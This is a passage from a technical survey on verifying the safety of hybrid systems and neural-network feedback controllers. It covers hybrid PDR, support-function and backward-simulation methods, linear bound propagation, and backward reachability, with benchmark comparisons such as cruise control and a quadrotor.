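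### Flows, jumps and stay conditions

All of this still assumes that the system moves in discrete steps. A hybrid system combines continuous flow with discrete jumps, and a hybrid automaton describes one with four ingredients:

- locations, which are the system's modes of operation, with an initial location and a condition on the initial values of the variables;
- a differential equation for each location;
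- a stay condition for each location, which must hold for as long as the system remains there;
- jumps between locations, each with a guard that must hold when the jump occurs and a command that may change the variables.

A control loop fits this form, since jumps can update the control input between flows, as *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) describes.

To handle flows in GPDR, Suenaga and Ishizawa extend the logic with a continuous reachability predicate, written ⟨D | φ₁⟩ φ₂. It holds in a state if the system can follow the differential equation D from there to a state where φ₂ holds, with φ₁ true throughout. Suppose a cart starts at rest at x = 0 and accelerates at a constant rate of 1, so that ẋ = v and v̇ = 1. After one second, x = 1/2 and v = 1, so the predicate ⟨D | x ≥ 0⟩ (x = 1/2 and v = 1) holds in the starting state. If φ₁ is x ≥ 1/4 instead, the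 predicate does not hold there, because the cart takes about 0.7 seconds to reach x = 1/4.

The new transformer uses this predicate in place of the discrete step. A state x′ belongs to T(S) if it is an initial state, or if S contains a state in which

⟨flow of the location | its stay condition⟩ (the guard of a jump holds and its command produces x′)

is true. One step of the search is thus a flow followed by a jump. The formula refers to the solutions of the differential equation without having to write them out, and most of GPDR's rules carry over unchanged.

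A system can become unsafe in the middle of a flow, but the ordinary frames describe only the states in which a flow begins. The hybrid version, HGPDR, therefore adds a remainder frame, which over-approximates the states the system can reach from the last frame by flowing without another jump. The algorithm looks for unsafe states in the remainder frame and traces them back to the ordinary frames.

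Suenaga and Ishizawa prove that HGPDR is sound, meaning that the system is safe if HGPDR terminates with an invariant and unsafe if it terminates with a chain back to an initial state. They also assume that the questions about flows are answered correctly. They do not prove that HGPDR terminates, and no method could terminate with a correct answer on every hybrid automaton, because the safety question is undecidable.

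### What the prototype verified

The prototype's tests used a single automaton with two variables and two locations. Both locations have the flow ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, which carries the state anticlockwise around the origin. The system can stay in the first location while y ≥ 0 and in the second while y ≤ 0, so it jumps as it crosses the x-axis. The tests all used the safety property x ≤ 1 and varied only the initial condition.

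| Initial condition in the first location | Result | Hints from the user |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 and y = 0 | safe | 5 |
| x ≤ 1/2 | unsafe | 5 |
| x and y both between 0 and 1/2 | safe | 8 |

The first case is trivial because the flow never leaves the origin, yet it still took five hints. In the second, the prototype found a run that starts near x = 0.49, y = 1.94 and circles through the lower half-plane to x = 2.001. In the third, every initial state is within about 0.707 of the origin, so no run can reach x = 1. A person can see this from the symmetry of the flow, but the prototype could not use that symmetry.

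The hints were necessary because the prototype checks whether a flow from a frame can reach a state s by simulating the differential equation backward from s. If the path meets the frame while the stay condition holds, the prototype has found a predecessor. If the path violates the stay condition first, s is unreachable from the frame and the algorithm needs a lemma. If neither happens within the simulated time, the verification aborts.

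For a differential equation, finding the predecessor of one state is fairly easy, but generalising is hard. A simulated path shows only that one point is unreachable, whereas the multipliers in a linear proof also exclude neighbouring points. The user has to supply a predicate that includes every state the flow can reach from the frame and excludes s.

In the third case, one such state was x = 0.9985, y = −1.889 in the second location. The user answered with a box, x between −0.707 and 0.707 and y between −0.707 and 0, together with the initial square. This is looser than the arc the system follows, but it let the search continue. So the user did the work that PDR's efficiency mainly depends on, up to eight times for a system with two variables.

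The prototype also requires each jump to either leave a variable unchanged or replace it with a multiple of itself plus or minus a constant, so every state has at most one predecessor through that jump. This restriction rules out even a linear controller that computes its output from position and speed together. The prototype's numerical simulation is also approximate, so the soundness theorem covers the procedure but not, strictly, every answer the prototype gives.

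### How far automation has come

Timed automata are the easiest case, because every clock has the flow ċ = 1. Kindermann, Junttila and Niemelä (2012) extended IC3 to them by grouping clock values into finitely many regions. *Timed Automata Verification via IC3 with Zones* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) instead uses zones, which are sets defined by bounds on clocks and on their differences. *Incremental Inductive Verification of Parameterized Timed Systems* (Isenberg, 2017) extends that algorithm to families of networks of timed automata. The extended algorithm starts with the smallest network and uses each result to reason about the entire family.

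For somewhat richer flows, the usual approach is to remove the differential equation before the search starts. HyComp, a model checker from 2015, adds a variable δ for elapsed time and turns each flow into a discrete step (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, *HYCOMP*). For example, if water enters a tank at a rate of at most 2, the translated step lets the total inflow rise by at most 2δ. The predicate-based IC3 then runs without hints. The translation is exact for systems with constant bounds on the rates. For linear differential equations, HyComp uses an over-approximation, which can prove safety but may produce false alarms. HyComp cannot use IC3 for flows that are polynomials in time.

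One evaluation compared HyComp with SpaceEx, which computes reachable sets, on systems with constant rate bounds. HyComp solved 78 instances and SpaceEx 46, excluding the navigation problems with a deliberately false property, of which they solved 45 and 42. The published totals, 123 and 46, include those problems for HyComp but not for SpaceEx. Most of HyComp's lead came from two benchmarks, a robot controller and a nuclear reactor, on which it solved 28 instances and SpaceEx two. Both tools solved all 28 of the simpler safe navigation problems, but SpaceEx took 44 seconds and HyComp 1,823.

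For systems described by polynomial differential equations, another method divides the state space into cells according to the signs of chosen polynomials. Checking whether a flow can cross from one cell to the next is then a problem in nonlinear arithmetic, and a model checker can search the cells much as it searches predicates. Someone has to choose the polynomials, though, and a poor choice leaves the result inconclusive.

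Other tools could replace simulation for some of the questions that arise in HGPDR's prototype. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) presents dReal, a solver for formulas that contain differential equations, including conditions that must hold throughout a flow. It handled benchmarks with several hundred nonlinear equations and variables. dReal would automate the yes-or-no answers, up to a small numerical tolerance, but not the generalisation that follows a "no".

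Checking a finished invariant is also much easier than finding one. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) notes that a program can check a given convex linear invariant in polynomial time for linear hybrid automata, whose rates obey constant linear constraints. For more general flows, *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* shows that a given invariant is enough to complete the safety proof in a logic for hybrid systems, provided the invariant's inductive step still holds under small perturbations.

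There seems to be no successor to HGPDR that finds its own hints. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists five tools that took part in the 2025 competition for nonlinear continuous and hybrid systems: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach and KeYmaera X. The first four enclose reachable states and the fifth is a theorem prover, so none runs a PDR search.

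## Following only the directions a safety property mentions

Even without a full PDR search, a verifier can use a safety property to choose which directions to compute. If the property limits a single linear expression, the verifier can carry that expression backward through the system and bound it over the initial states, without describing the reachable set in any other direction. For a linear plant, this method is exact and takes very little computation. A neural controller makes it approximate and reintroduces variables that the property does not mention.

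### One constraint on a linear plant

Suppose the state moves from x to Ax in each step, where A is a matrix, and the property is c·x ≤ d. The expression c·x is a weighted sum of the state variables, with the entries of c as weights. After k steps the state is Aᵏx₀, and

c·(Aᵏx₀) = ((Aᵀ)ᵏc)·x₀.

Here Aᵀ is the transpose of A, which has A's rows and columns exchanged. The left side moves the state forward and then evaluates the expression. The right side moves the weights backward and applies them to the initial state, so this calculation doesn't use the reachable set.

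What remains is to find the largest value of a linear expression over the initial set, which is what a support function gives. Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018), in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, define the support function of a set X in a direction ℓ as

ρ(ℓ) = the maximum of ℓ·x over all x in X.

The property therefore holds after k steps exactly when the support function of X₀ in the direction (Aᵀ)ᵏc is at most d. If X₀ is a box, its support function in a direction ℓ is the value of ℓ·x at the centre plus, for each side, half the width times the absolute value of the corresponding entry of ℓ. Each step needs one more multiplication of a vector by Aᵀ, so checking one constraint for k steps takes k matrix-vector products. If a disturbance from a set W acts in every step, the bound gains one support function of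 W per step and stays exact.

For example, take a plant with a position p and a speed v, both initially between −1 and 1:

p′ = p/2 + v,  v′ = −p/2 + v/2.

The property is p ≤ 1.6, so the weights start as (1, 0).

| Step | Weights on the initial p and v | Exact largest p | Bound from drawing a new box after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25, 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
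| 3 | −0.625, 0.25 | 0.875 | 2.125 |
| 4 | −0.4375, −0.5 | 0.9375 | 2.5625 |

The exact bound satisfies the property at every step in the table. The boxes fail at step 2, because a box allows the largest p and the largest v to occur together. The backward calculation avoids this problem and doesn't require a bound on v.

Describing the whole set would take many more directions. A bounding box in n dimensions already needs 2n. For a general convex set, the number of directions needed for a relative error ε grows like (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹, according to a result cited by Bogomolov and colleagues. That number is manageable with two variables but far too large with twelve.

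### Linear systems with up to a billion variables

The saving grows with the size of the system. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, consider plants of the form ẋ = Ax, possibly with a constant added. The matrix exponential e^(At) maps the initial state to the state at time t. It is usually dense even when A is sparse, so storing it for a million variables would take about 8 terabytes of memory.

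The method never builds this matrix. It simulates the transposed system ẋ = Aᵀx, starting from the weights c. The simulation's state at time t is the direction in which to evaluate the initial set. One simulation per constraint covers all the time steps. If the initial states vary in fewer independent ways than there are constraints, simulating the original system forward takes fewer simulations, so the program does that instead.

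One of their examples is an oscillator with ẋ = y and ẏ = −x. It starts at x = −5 and y = y₀, with y₀ between 0 and 1, and the unsafe states are those with x = 4. At time 3π/4, the transposed simulation has turned the weights (1, 0) into (−0.707, 0.707), so x equals 3.54 + 0.707·y₀. This is 4 when y₀ is about 0.66. Because the calculation uses no over-approximation, this starting point gives an actual run that violates the property.

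On an electrical circuit with 10,923 variables, two constraints and 20,000 time steps, the program finished in 3.8 seconds. An earlier analysis of the same circuit had taken just over 24 hours. The largest test concerned heat spreading through a block, which the researchers divided into a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points. This grid has a billion temperatures, but the question concerned only the one at the centre. The paper gives the computing time as about 30 hours in its text, but as 13 hours and 26 minutes in its table of results.

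This system was unusually favourable. Each temperature depends directly only on itself and its neighbours, the matrix is symmetric, and only the temperature of the heated corner was uncertain in the initial states. The program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with an error target, and checks the property only at the time steps. A strict proof would also have to cover rounding errors and the time between steps.

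Bogomolov and colleagues implemented an algorithm in JuliaReach that divides the variables into pairs and computes a two-dimensional set for each pair, while the matrices keep their full size. The algorithm can skip every pair that the property does not involve. In a system with six variables and the property 2x₁ − 3x₅ < 10, it can ignore x₃ and x₄ entirely. From the other two pairs, it needs only an upper bound on x₁ and a lower bound on x₅.

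The algorithm doesn't track how variables in different pairs relate to each other, so it may combine the highest x₁ with the lowest x₅ even if they never occur together. This error is limited because the algorithm computes each step's sets directly from the initial set using the power Aᵏ. If the input sets are constant, errors at one step therefore don't carry over to later steps.

The results depend on how many variables the property involves. For a version of the same circuit with a property about two variables, the algorithm took 435 seconds and Hylaa, an older tool by Bak, took 34,400. For a system with a property that involved all 84 variables, Hylaa was about six times as fast. For two other systems, with 270 and 1,006 variables, the property involved half of the variables in one case and all of them in the other. JuliaReach's bounds were too loose to prove either property at Hylaa's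 step size, though it succeeded with a larger step. The backward simulation of Bak and colleagues avoids this difficulty because a weighted sum of variables is a single direction, even when it includes a thousand of them.

### Pulling a constraint back through a network

A loop with a neural network has no single matrix A to transpose. Linear bound propagation supplies a substitute that is valid for a limited set of states. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, apply it to plants of the form x′ = Ax + Bu with u = N(x). They first use CROWN to find two linear expressions in x, one that is never below the network's output on the current set of states and one that is never above it. The quantity they want to bound is

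c·x′ = c·Ax + (c·B)u.

To find its largest value, they replace each control input with its upper expression if its coefficient in c·B is positive, and with its lower expression if the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in x, so the same one-line formula as before gives its maximum over a box. Because the expression still contains the state, a term from the plant can cancel a term from the controller.

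Inside the network, the same rule applies to every neuron. Consider a ReLU neuron whose input is z = x + 1, with x between −2 and 2, so that z lies in [−1, 3]. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, which gives 0.75(z + 1). For the lower line, any line s·z with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. Here we take s = 1. Suppose the plant and the neuron together give

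x′ = x − ½·ReLU(x + 1).

Because the ReLU has a negative coefficient, its lower line gives the upper bound x′ ≤ x − ½(x + 1) = ½x − ½, which is at most 0.5. Its upper line gives the lower bound x′ ≥ x − ½·0.75(x + 2) = 0.625x − 0.75, which is at least −2. Both bounds happen to be exact. If we kept only the ranges of x and of the neuron's output, we would get the looser bounds −3.5 ≤ x′ ≤ 2.

The best lower line depends on the expression being bounded. If the neuron's weight were −2 instead of −½, the true maximum of x′ would be −1. A lower line with slope 1 would give the bound 0, slope 0 would give 2, and slope ½ would give exactly −1. A refinement called α-CROWN, which the competition tool CROWN-Reach uses, searches for the slopes that give the best bound on a given expression, so the property affects even how a single neuron is approximated.

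In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works toward the input. At each layer it multiplies the current weights by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix, then replaces every neuron of the layer below with one of its two lines. This closely resembles multiplying by Aᵀ in the linear case, except that the choice of lines depends on the signs of the weights, so each direction produces its own sequence of matrices.

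Everett and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation. With splitting, their bounds had a fifth of the earlier method's excess and took 1/150 of the computing time. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables.

### Why one direction is no longer enough

The line 0.75(z + 1) lies above the ReLU function only when z is between −1 and 3. At z = 5 the line gives 4.5, but the neuron's output is 5, so a bound based on that line would be false. The verifier therefore needs a guaranteed input range for each neuron before it can use that neuron's two lines.

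Each range has an upper and a lower bound on a neuron's input, and tight bounds require their own backward calculations through the earlier layers. The cruise-control network has 100 neurons, so the analysis may compute up to 200 of these bounds before the one that the property requires. The property determines how to combine the lines, but most of the computation goes into finding the ranges where the lines are valid.

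The ranges in the first layer depend on the ranges of the state variables the network reads, so the verifier needs the ranges of those variables at every control step, even if the property does not mention them. The algorithm of Everett and colleagues therefore encloses the complete state after each step in a box or in a polytope with chosen faces, and starts the next step from that enclosure.

The alternative is to join several copies of the loop and treat them as one long computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes both running the analysis T times, once per step, and running it once over T copies of the loop. The second option pulls the constraint back to the initial set without a box in between, which can tighten the bound. For the plant with position and speed, the bound after two steps is 1.25 if we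 pull the constraint through both steps and 1.75 if we draw a box after the first.

The joined computation still needs a range for every neuron in every copy. A backward calculation for a neuron in the tenth copy passes through the nine earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Approximation errors from the earlier copies also carry over into the later ranges, which makes the later lines looser. Joining a few steps at a time is a compromise between the two options.

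Chaudhury and colleagues use the step-by-step analysis and change the controller instead, by adding the volume of the computed bounds to the quantity that training minimises. In one test, two controllers steered a simple vehicle in almost the same way, but the one trained with a heavier penalty on volume had much tighter bounds. The researchers expect that equally tight bounds for the other controller would take much more computation, such as a single analysis of all the steps. Changing the training doesn't help an engineer who has to verify an existing controller.

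A verifier can also work step by step without losing the relations between variables. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, point out that the method of Everett and colleagues loses these relations from one reading to the next. Their method gives each uncertain quantity a named symbol with a value between −1 and 1, and writes both the state and the control input in terms of these symbols, so that equal terms cancel. The verifier can evaluate the property's expression at any step with these relations intact. Approximation errors introduce new symbols, so the method has to merge the less important ones to keep the calculation manageable, and each merger loses some relations.

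*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses polynomials in shared symbols and improves the approximation of smooth functions such as tanh. The largest initial set that could be certified became 5% wider on a cruise-control loop with a tanh network, and the gain reached 67% on another benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest gains in most closed loops to the way the method represents sets, which was the same in both versions they compared. Better approximations of individual functions therefore do not remove the drawbacks of carrying a complete set from step to step.

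### Cruise control: six state variables and one inequality

In the cruise-control benchmark, the safety property is

x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 10,

where "ego" refers to the following car, the one that the network controls. The other three state variables, which are the lead car's speed and both accelerations, have weight zero. At the start x_lead is at least 90, x_ego is at most 11 and v_ego is at most 30.2. The smallest possible value of the left side is therefore 90 − 11 − 1.4·30.2 = 36.72, so the initial margin is at least 26.72 metres.

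The network receives five numbers. The desired speed (30 metres per second) and the time gap (1.4 seconds) are constants. The other three are the following car's speed, the gap between the cars and their relative speed. These inputs and the equations of motion that Sasaki and colleagues list determine what a verifier can leave out.

| State variables | In the property? | Does the network read them? | What a verifier can do |
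|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of both cars | only their difference | only their difference | replace both with the gap |
| Following car's speed | yes | yes | keep it |
| Following car's acceleration | no | no | keep it, because it changes the speed |
| Lead car's speed | no | as part of the relative speed | compute it in advance |
| Lead car's acceleration | no | no | compute it in advance |

The gap can replace the two positions without loss, since neither the plant nor the network depends on where the cars are on the road. The lead car brakes the same way whatever the following car does, so a tool can enclose the lead car's speed for the whole five seconds before analysing the network. This leaves the gap and the following car's speed and acceleration as the three variables that interact with the controller.

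The acceleration has to stay even though neither the property nor the network uses it. The margin changes at the rate

v_lead − v_ego − 1.4·a_ego,

so if we move the property back by a short time, its weights spread to both speeds and to the following car's acceleration. One more layer back comes the network's command, which drives that acceleration. Over the last control step, a stronger command to accelerate can only reduce the margin. The verifier therefore needs an upper bound on the command there, and no lower bound.

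A rough calculation shows that the proof requires little. Ignoring air drag, which is small in this model, the lead car loses 9 metres per second over the five seconds. If the following car held its highest initial speed of 30.2 metres per second, the margin would still be about 15 metres at the end. A constant command of 1 metre per second squared would reduce that margin by 16.6 metres. To violate the property, the network would have to command an average acceleration of roughly 0.9 or more while the car ahead is braking. The proof is therefore complete if a verifier can show that the command always stays below 0.9. To show this, the verifier needs ranges for the three quantities the network reads, but these can be quite loose.

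All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.1 seconds, but it solved a different problem, in which the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. It bounded the gap and the required distance separately, and the two ranges did not overlap. The margin is wide enough for separate bounds to prove the property, so the benchmark is too easy to show how much a verifier would gain by following the single expression.

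### A small weight does not make a variable irrelevant

In the cruise example, a verifier can drop the absolute positions because their influence is exactly zero. A trained network rarely gives an input a weight of exactly zero, and it is tempting to treat very small weights in the same way. The three-variable system from the PDR example shows why this fails. In that system z grows by 1 in every step, and the proof could ignore it because the network did not read it. Now let the network read z with a weight of 0.001:

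x′ = x/2 + 0.1·ReLU(y) + 0.001·z,  y′ = y/2,  z′ = z + 1.

The state is still unsafe if x ≥ 2. Once the influence of the initial x and y has died away, x follows 0.002·z − 0.004, so it reaches 2 when z reaches 1,002. Because z starts between 0 and 1, every run becomes unsafe after 1,001 or 1,002 steps. The old invariant, "x below 2 and y ≤ 10", therefore no longer holds.

The danger is easy to miss in the backward calculation. As the constraint moves back step by step, the weight on the initial z rises from 0.001 to 0.0015 and 0.00175, and levels off at 0.002. Since the initial z varies by only 1, its variation changes x by at most 0.002. The violation comes from the constant term, which grows by about 0.002 per step because z itself grows by 1 per step. A tool that discarded z because of its small weight would also discard this drift and wrongly report that the system is safe.

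A verifier can simplify the system soundly by replacing z with an interval that contains all its values within the time limit, instead of deleting it. During the first 50 steps the network reads values of z up to 50, which adds at most 0.05 to the control input and at most 0.1 to x. Without z, x never exceeds 1, so with z it stays below 1.1, and the system is safe for 50 steps. For 2,000 steps, by the same argument x could rise by about 4, and the proof rightly fails. A verifier therefore has to judge a variable by its weight multiplied by its range, accumulated over the steps, rather than by its weight alone.

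This kind of coupling comes from the controller. Even if the plant's equations keep two groups of variables separate, a network that takes both as input connects them. After one control step, the property's weights can spread to every variable in the network's input, and after a few more steps, to every variable that influences those.

### The quadrotor: a goal about altitude alone

The quadrotor benchmark shows how much computation this can take. The controller must bring the altitude from a starting value between −0.4 and 0.4 to a value between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there, with a time limit of five seconds. At any instant, this requirement sets only an upper and a lower bound on one variable.

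The equations in the competition report suggest that a verifier could leave out a few variables. In the plant, the north and east positions do not affect any other variable, and the yaw angle, which is the direction the quadrotor faces, affects only those two positions. The yaw rate stays at its initial value of zero because the quadrotor has the same moment of inertia about two of its axes and no torque acts about the third. If the network did not use the two positions or the yaw angle, the altitude would depend on eight of the twelve state variables, including itself. If the network uses them, they can affect the thrust, and the verifier has to keep all three.

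The three tools with a reported result for this benchmark differed widely, although they ran on the same hardware.

| Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, after dividing the initial set into 1,024 subsets | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | undecided | 10 s |

JuliaReach could prove the property only for a smaller initial set, in which the six uncertain variables vary by ±0.004 instead of ±0.4.

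CROWN-Reach made its 1,024 subsets by splitting the six uncertain variables into 8, 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1 parts. If these numbers follow the order in which Sasaki and colleagues list the variables, the first two are for the north and east positions, and splitting these multiplied the number of subsets by 64. Neither position can affect the altitude through the plant alone, so these splits could tighten the altitude bounds only if the network reads the positions. Checking which inputs influence the altitude might therefore show either that the splits are necessary or that most of the hour of computation was avoidable.

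All three tools enclose the full state and differ in many other ways, so their times do not measure the value of following a single direction. CORA's much shorter time shows that the benchmark does not require a thousand subsets. The competition did not test how much a bound on altitude alone could reduce the work. Such a method would still have to find ranges for every network input at each of the 50 control steps.

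## Working backward from the unsafe states through the controller

A safety property also determines the region of states that can lead to a violation, and the system is safe if it starts outside that region. For a plant without a neural network, computing this region takes little more than a change of variables in the forward method, as Everett and colleagues note, but computing it with a neural controller is much harder.

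*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which backward analysis is worth the extra computation. A network steers a robot around an obstacle at the origin. The robot starts near (−5, 0), and its exact starting position determines whether it passes above or below the obstacle. A forward method that keeps one box per step has to enclose both groups of runs, so the box soon covers the obstacle between them. Splitting the initial set would help only if a cut fell exactly where the network switches between passing above and passing below. The backward sets stay close to the obstacle and never touch the initial set, which proves the system safe. The backward analysis took 2 seconds, while the forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but could not prove safety.

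### States that may reach a target and states that must

A disturbance such as wind gives a state several possible successors. Akinwande and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of predecessor for a target set X:

- may(X) contains every state with at least one possible successor in X;
- must(X) contains every state whose possible successors all lie in X.

For example, suppose a controlled plant moves from x to x/2 + w, where the disturbance w can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, and a state is unsafe if x ≥ 2. The next state can be unsafe if x/2 + 0.5 ≥ 2, which means x ≥ 3, and must be unsafe if x/2 − 0.5 ≥ 2, which means x ≥ 5. Without the disturbance, both limits would be 4.

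A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the may-predecessors of the unsafe set, because a missing state could hide a violation, while an extra state can at worst make the proof fail. Many specifications also require the system to reach a goal. Proving this requires an under-approximation of the goal's must-predecessors, because every state in the computed set has to lead to the goal.

May-predecessors and must-predecessors are easy to confuse. In January 2026, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues published *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short outline without experiments. They defined only must-predecessors and used them for safety as well. In the example, this definition would leave x = 4 out of the dangerous region, although its successor can be as large as 2.5. The calculation they proposed was still sound, because it let the solver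 choose the disturbance and so enclosed the may-predecessors. Their later paper corrects the definition.

### Why a ReLU network is hard to run backward

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input of zero or less, so an output of zero does not determine the input. The weight matrices may not be invertible either. The best one can do is compute the preimage of a target set, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps into the target set.

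*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes how to work backward through a network exactly, one layer at a time from the output. For an affine layer y = Wx + b, the condition Cy ≤ d becomes CWx ≤ d − Cb. For the ReLU functions, the algorithm has to treat each pattern of active neurons separately.

One of their examples has two neurons, with inputs x₁ and x₂. The output is 2 − 0.46·ReLU(x₁) + 0.32·ReLU(x₂), and the target is the interval from 2 to 3.

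| Active neurons | Output | Inputs that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2 − 0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ | the strip where −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ is between 0 and 1 |
| only the first | 2 − 0.46x₁ | none, because the output is below 2 |
| only the second | 2 + 0.32x₂ | those with x₂ ≤ 3.125 |
| neither | 2 | all |

The preimage is a union of three polyhedra, and it is unbounded and not convex. The points (0, −5) and (10, 15) both belong to it, with outputs 2 and 2.2, but their midpoint, (5, 5), does not, because its output is 1.3. Any convex set that encloses the preimage therefore also includes inputs whose outputs lie outside the target.

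A preimage can also fall into separate parts. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20 and then asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. The answer was two intervals, roughly from −81 to −77 and from 68 to 71. (For the true parabola they are near −45 and 45, so the network extrapolates badly.)

In a deeper network, every piece splits again at the next layer. An example in *When to Trust AI* (2023) goes from four pieces to 16. A network with k layers of n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᵏⁿ pieces, or about 10³⁰ for the cruise-control network, which has five layers of 20 neurons. Forets and Schilling found that most pieces are empty when the layers are wide, but an algorithm still has to find the others. Analyzing multiple time steps makes this worse. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), which computes exact preimages, treats T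 steps of a network that models the whole loop as one network T times as deep.

### Enclosing the predecessors with forward tools

The first backward method of Everett and colleagues, from 2021, under-approximated the set of states that are guaranteed to reach a target. This is useful for goals but cannot prove safety. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, found a way to over-approximate the predecessors for linear plants without inverting the network:

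1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted control input leads to the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for the lower limit and one for the upper.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output over this box between two linear expressions in the state.
3. Solve the linear programs again, now allowing only control inputs between the two expressions. This gives a smaller box that still contains all the true predecessors.

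The method goes back several steps by using each box as the target for the next step, and the errors accumulate as they do in the forward direction. On a plant with two variables, the last box had excess area equal to 22 times the area of the tightest possible box. A second pass, which also requires each state to lead through the later boxes, reduced the excess to 2.7 times that area and raised the computing time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

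Rober, Katz and colleagues then improved the splitting. Their program simulates random states to estimate where the true predecessors lie, and splits the parts of the box that extend furthest beyond them. On a linear quadrotor model with six variables, this reduced the computing time from 1,365 to 28 seconds. They also handled nonlinear plants by replacing the linear programs with MILPs, which can encode a ReLU network exactly. A version of this method appears in later comparisons as HyBReach-MILP.

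The backward sets can also reveal a design fault. In one test the network chose the robot's heading as an angle between 0 and 2π, and the backward sets extended to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should have been driving away. The correct heading there was close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it, both of which point right. But a ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between them it had to output π, which sent the robot left into the obstacle. The proof still succeeded because the robot started on the other side of the obstacle. If the designers had measured angles from −π to π, the fault would have been on the robot's side.

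### Why the initial search domain matters

The weak point of the three-step method is the first box. It has to allow for every permitted control input, so it is often much larger than the set of true predecessors, and the linear bounds on the network are loose over a large box. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses the result of one round as the domain for the next. Each round bounds the network over a smaller set, so the bounds are tighter and the resulting set is usually smaller again.

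The one-neuron loop from the previous section, x′ = x − ½·ReLU(x + 1), shows the effect. Suppose the unsafe states are those between 1 and 2. The states that lead there in one step are exactly those between 3 and 5. We start with the domain from −10 to 10, over which the neuron's input lies between −9 and 11. The two lines for the neuron then give

0.725x − 2.75 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x − 0.5.

For x′ to lie between 1 and 2, the upper bound must be at least 1 and the lower bound at most 2, which leaves the states between 3 and 6.55. On this smaller domain the neuron is always on, so the bounds become exact and the second round returns the states between 3 and 5. If we had started with the domain from −100 to 100, the first round would have left the states between 3 and 36.5.

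The domain must not be too small either, because the result covers only predecessors inside it. A proof is valid only if the system cannot reach the unsafe set through states outside the domain.

DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes and uses the target's faces as the directions in which it bounds the next set. The unsafe set therefore determines the directions as well as the region. On the plant with two variables, DRIP's error was 1/371 of the earlier method's, with a similar computing time of about 0.3 seconds. However, every round adds faces, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

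For the robot and its obstacle, one backward step was enough to prove safety for all time. After 15 rounds, the computed predecessors of the obstacle all lay inside it, so no state outside the obstacle leads into it. The states outside the obstacle therefore form an inductive invariant.

### Refinement for nonlinear plants

The linear bounds in DRIP require a linear plant. Akinwande and colleagues extend the refinement loop to nonlinear ones in an algorithm called DRiPy. Their systems move in discrete steps of length δ. For each state variable xᵢ, the algorithm solves the problem

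minimise xᵢ subject to x′ = x + (y + u + ε)·δ,

where y lies within piecewise-linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear function f(x), u is the network's output for x, ε is an allowed disturbance, x′ lies in the target, and x lies in the domain D. Maximising xᵢ gives the upper limit. With n variables, the 2n answers define a box that contains all may-predecessors in D.

Whole-number variables enter through the neurons. In the standard encoding, a neuron with input z between L and U and output h has a variable a that is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on, with the constraints

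h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The encoding of the network is therefore exact for any domain. But a larger domain loosens the bounds on f and leaves more neurons undecided, which makes the problem slower to solve. After each round, DRiPy takes the new box as D and recomputes the bounds on f and which neurons are undecided. It stops when a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds. It can also put several steps into one problem.

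The tests used three systems from the ARCH competition. TORA is a cart with a rotating weight and has four state variables. The unicycle is a simple car model and also has four. The attitude system has six, which describe the orientation and rotation of an aircraft. For each system, Akinwande and colleagues trained three networks, with half as many neurons as the competition's controller, the same number, and twice as many. The networks for TORA and attitude have three hidden layers, and those for the unicycle have one. The table gives the time and the volume of the computed set for five backward steps from the unsafe set.

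| System | Neurons per hidden layer | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 50 | 1.1 s; 0.144 | 1.6 s; 0.167 | 5.2 s; 0.0416 |
| TORA | 100 | 1.1 s; 0.139 | 2.6 s; 0.157 | 5.2 s; 0.0411 |
| TORA | 200 | 1.4 s; 0.144 | 2.5 s; 0.166 | 6.7 s; 0.0416 |
| Unicycle | 250 | 5,501 s; 1,840 | 61 s; 151 | 1,898 s; 40 |
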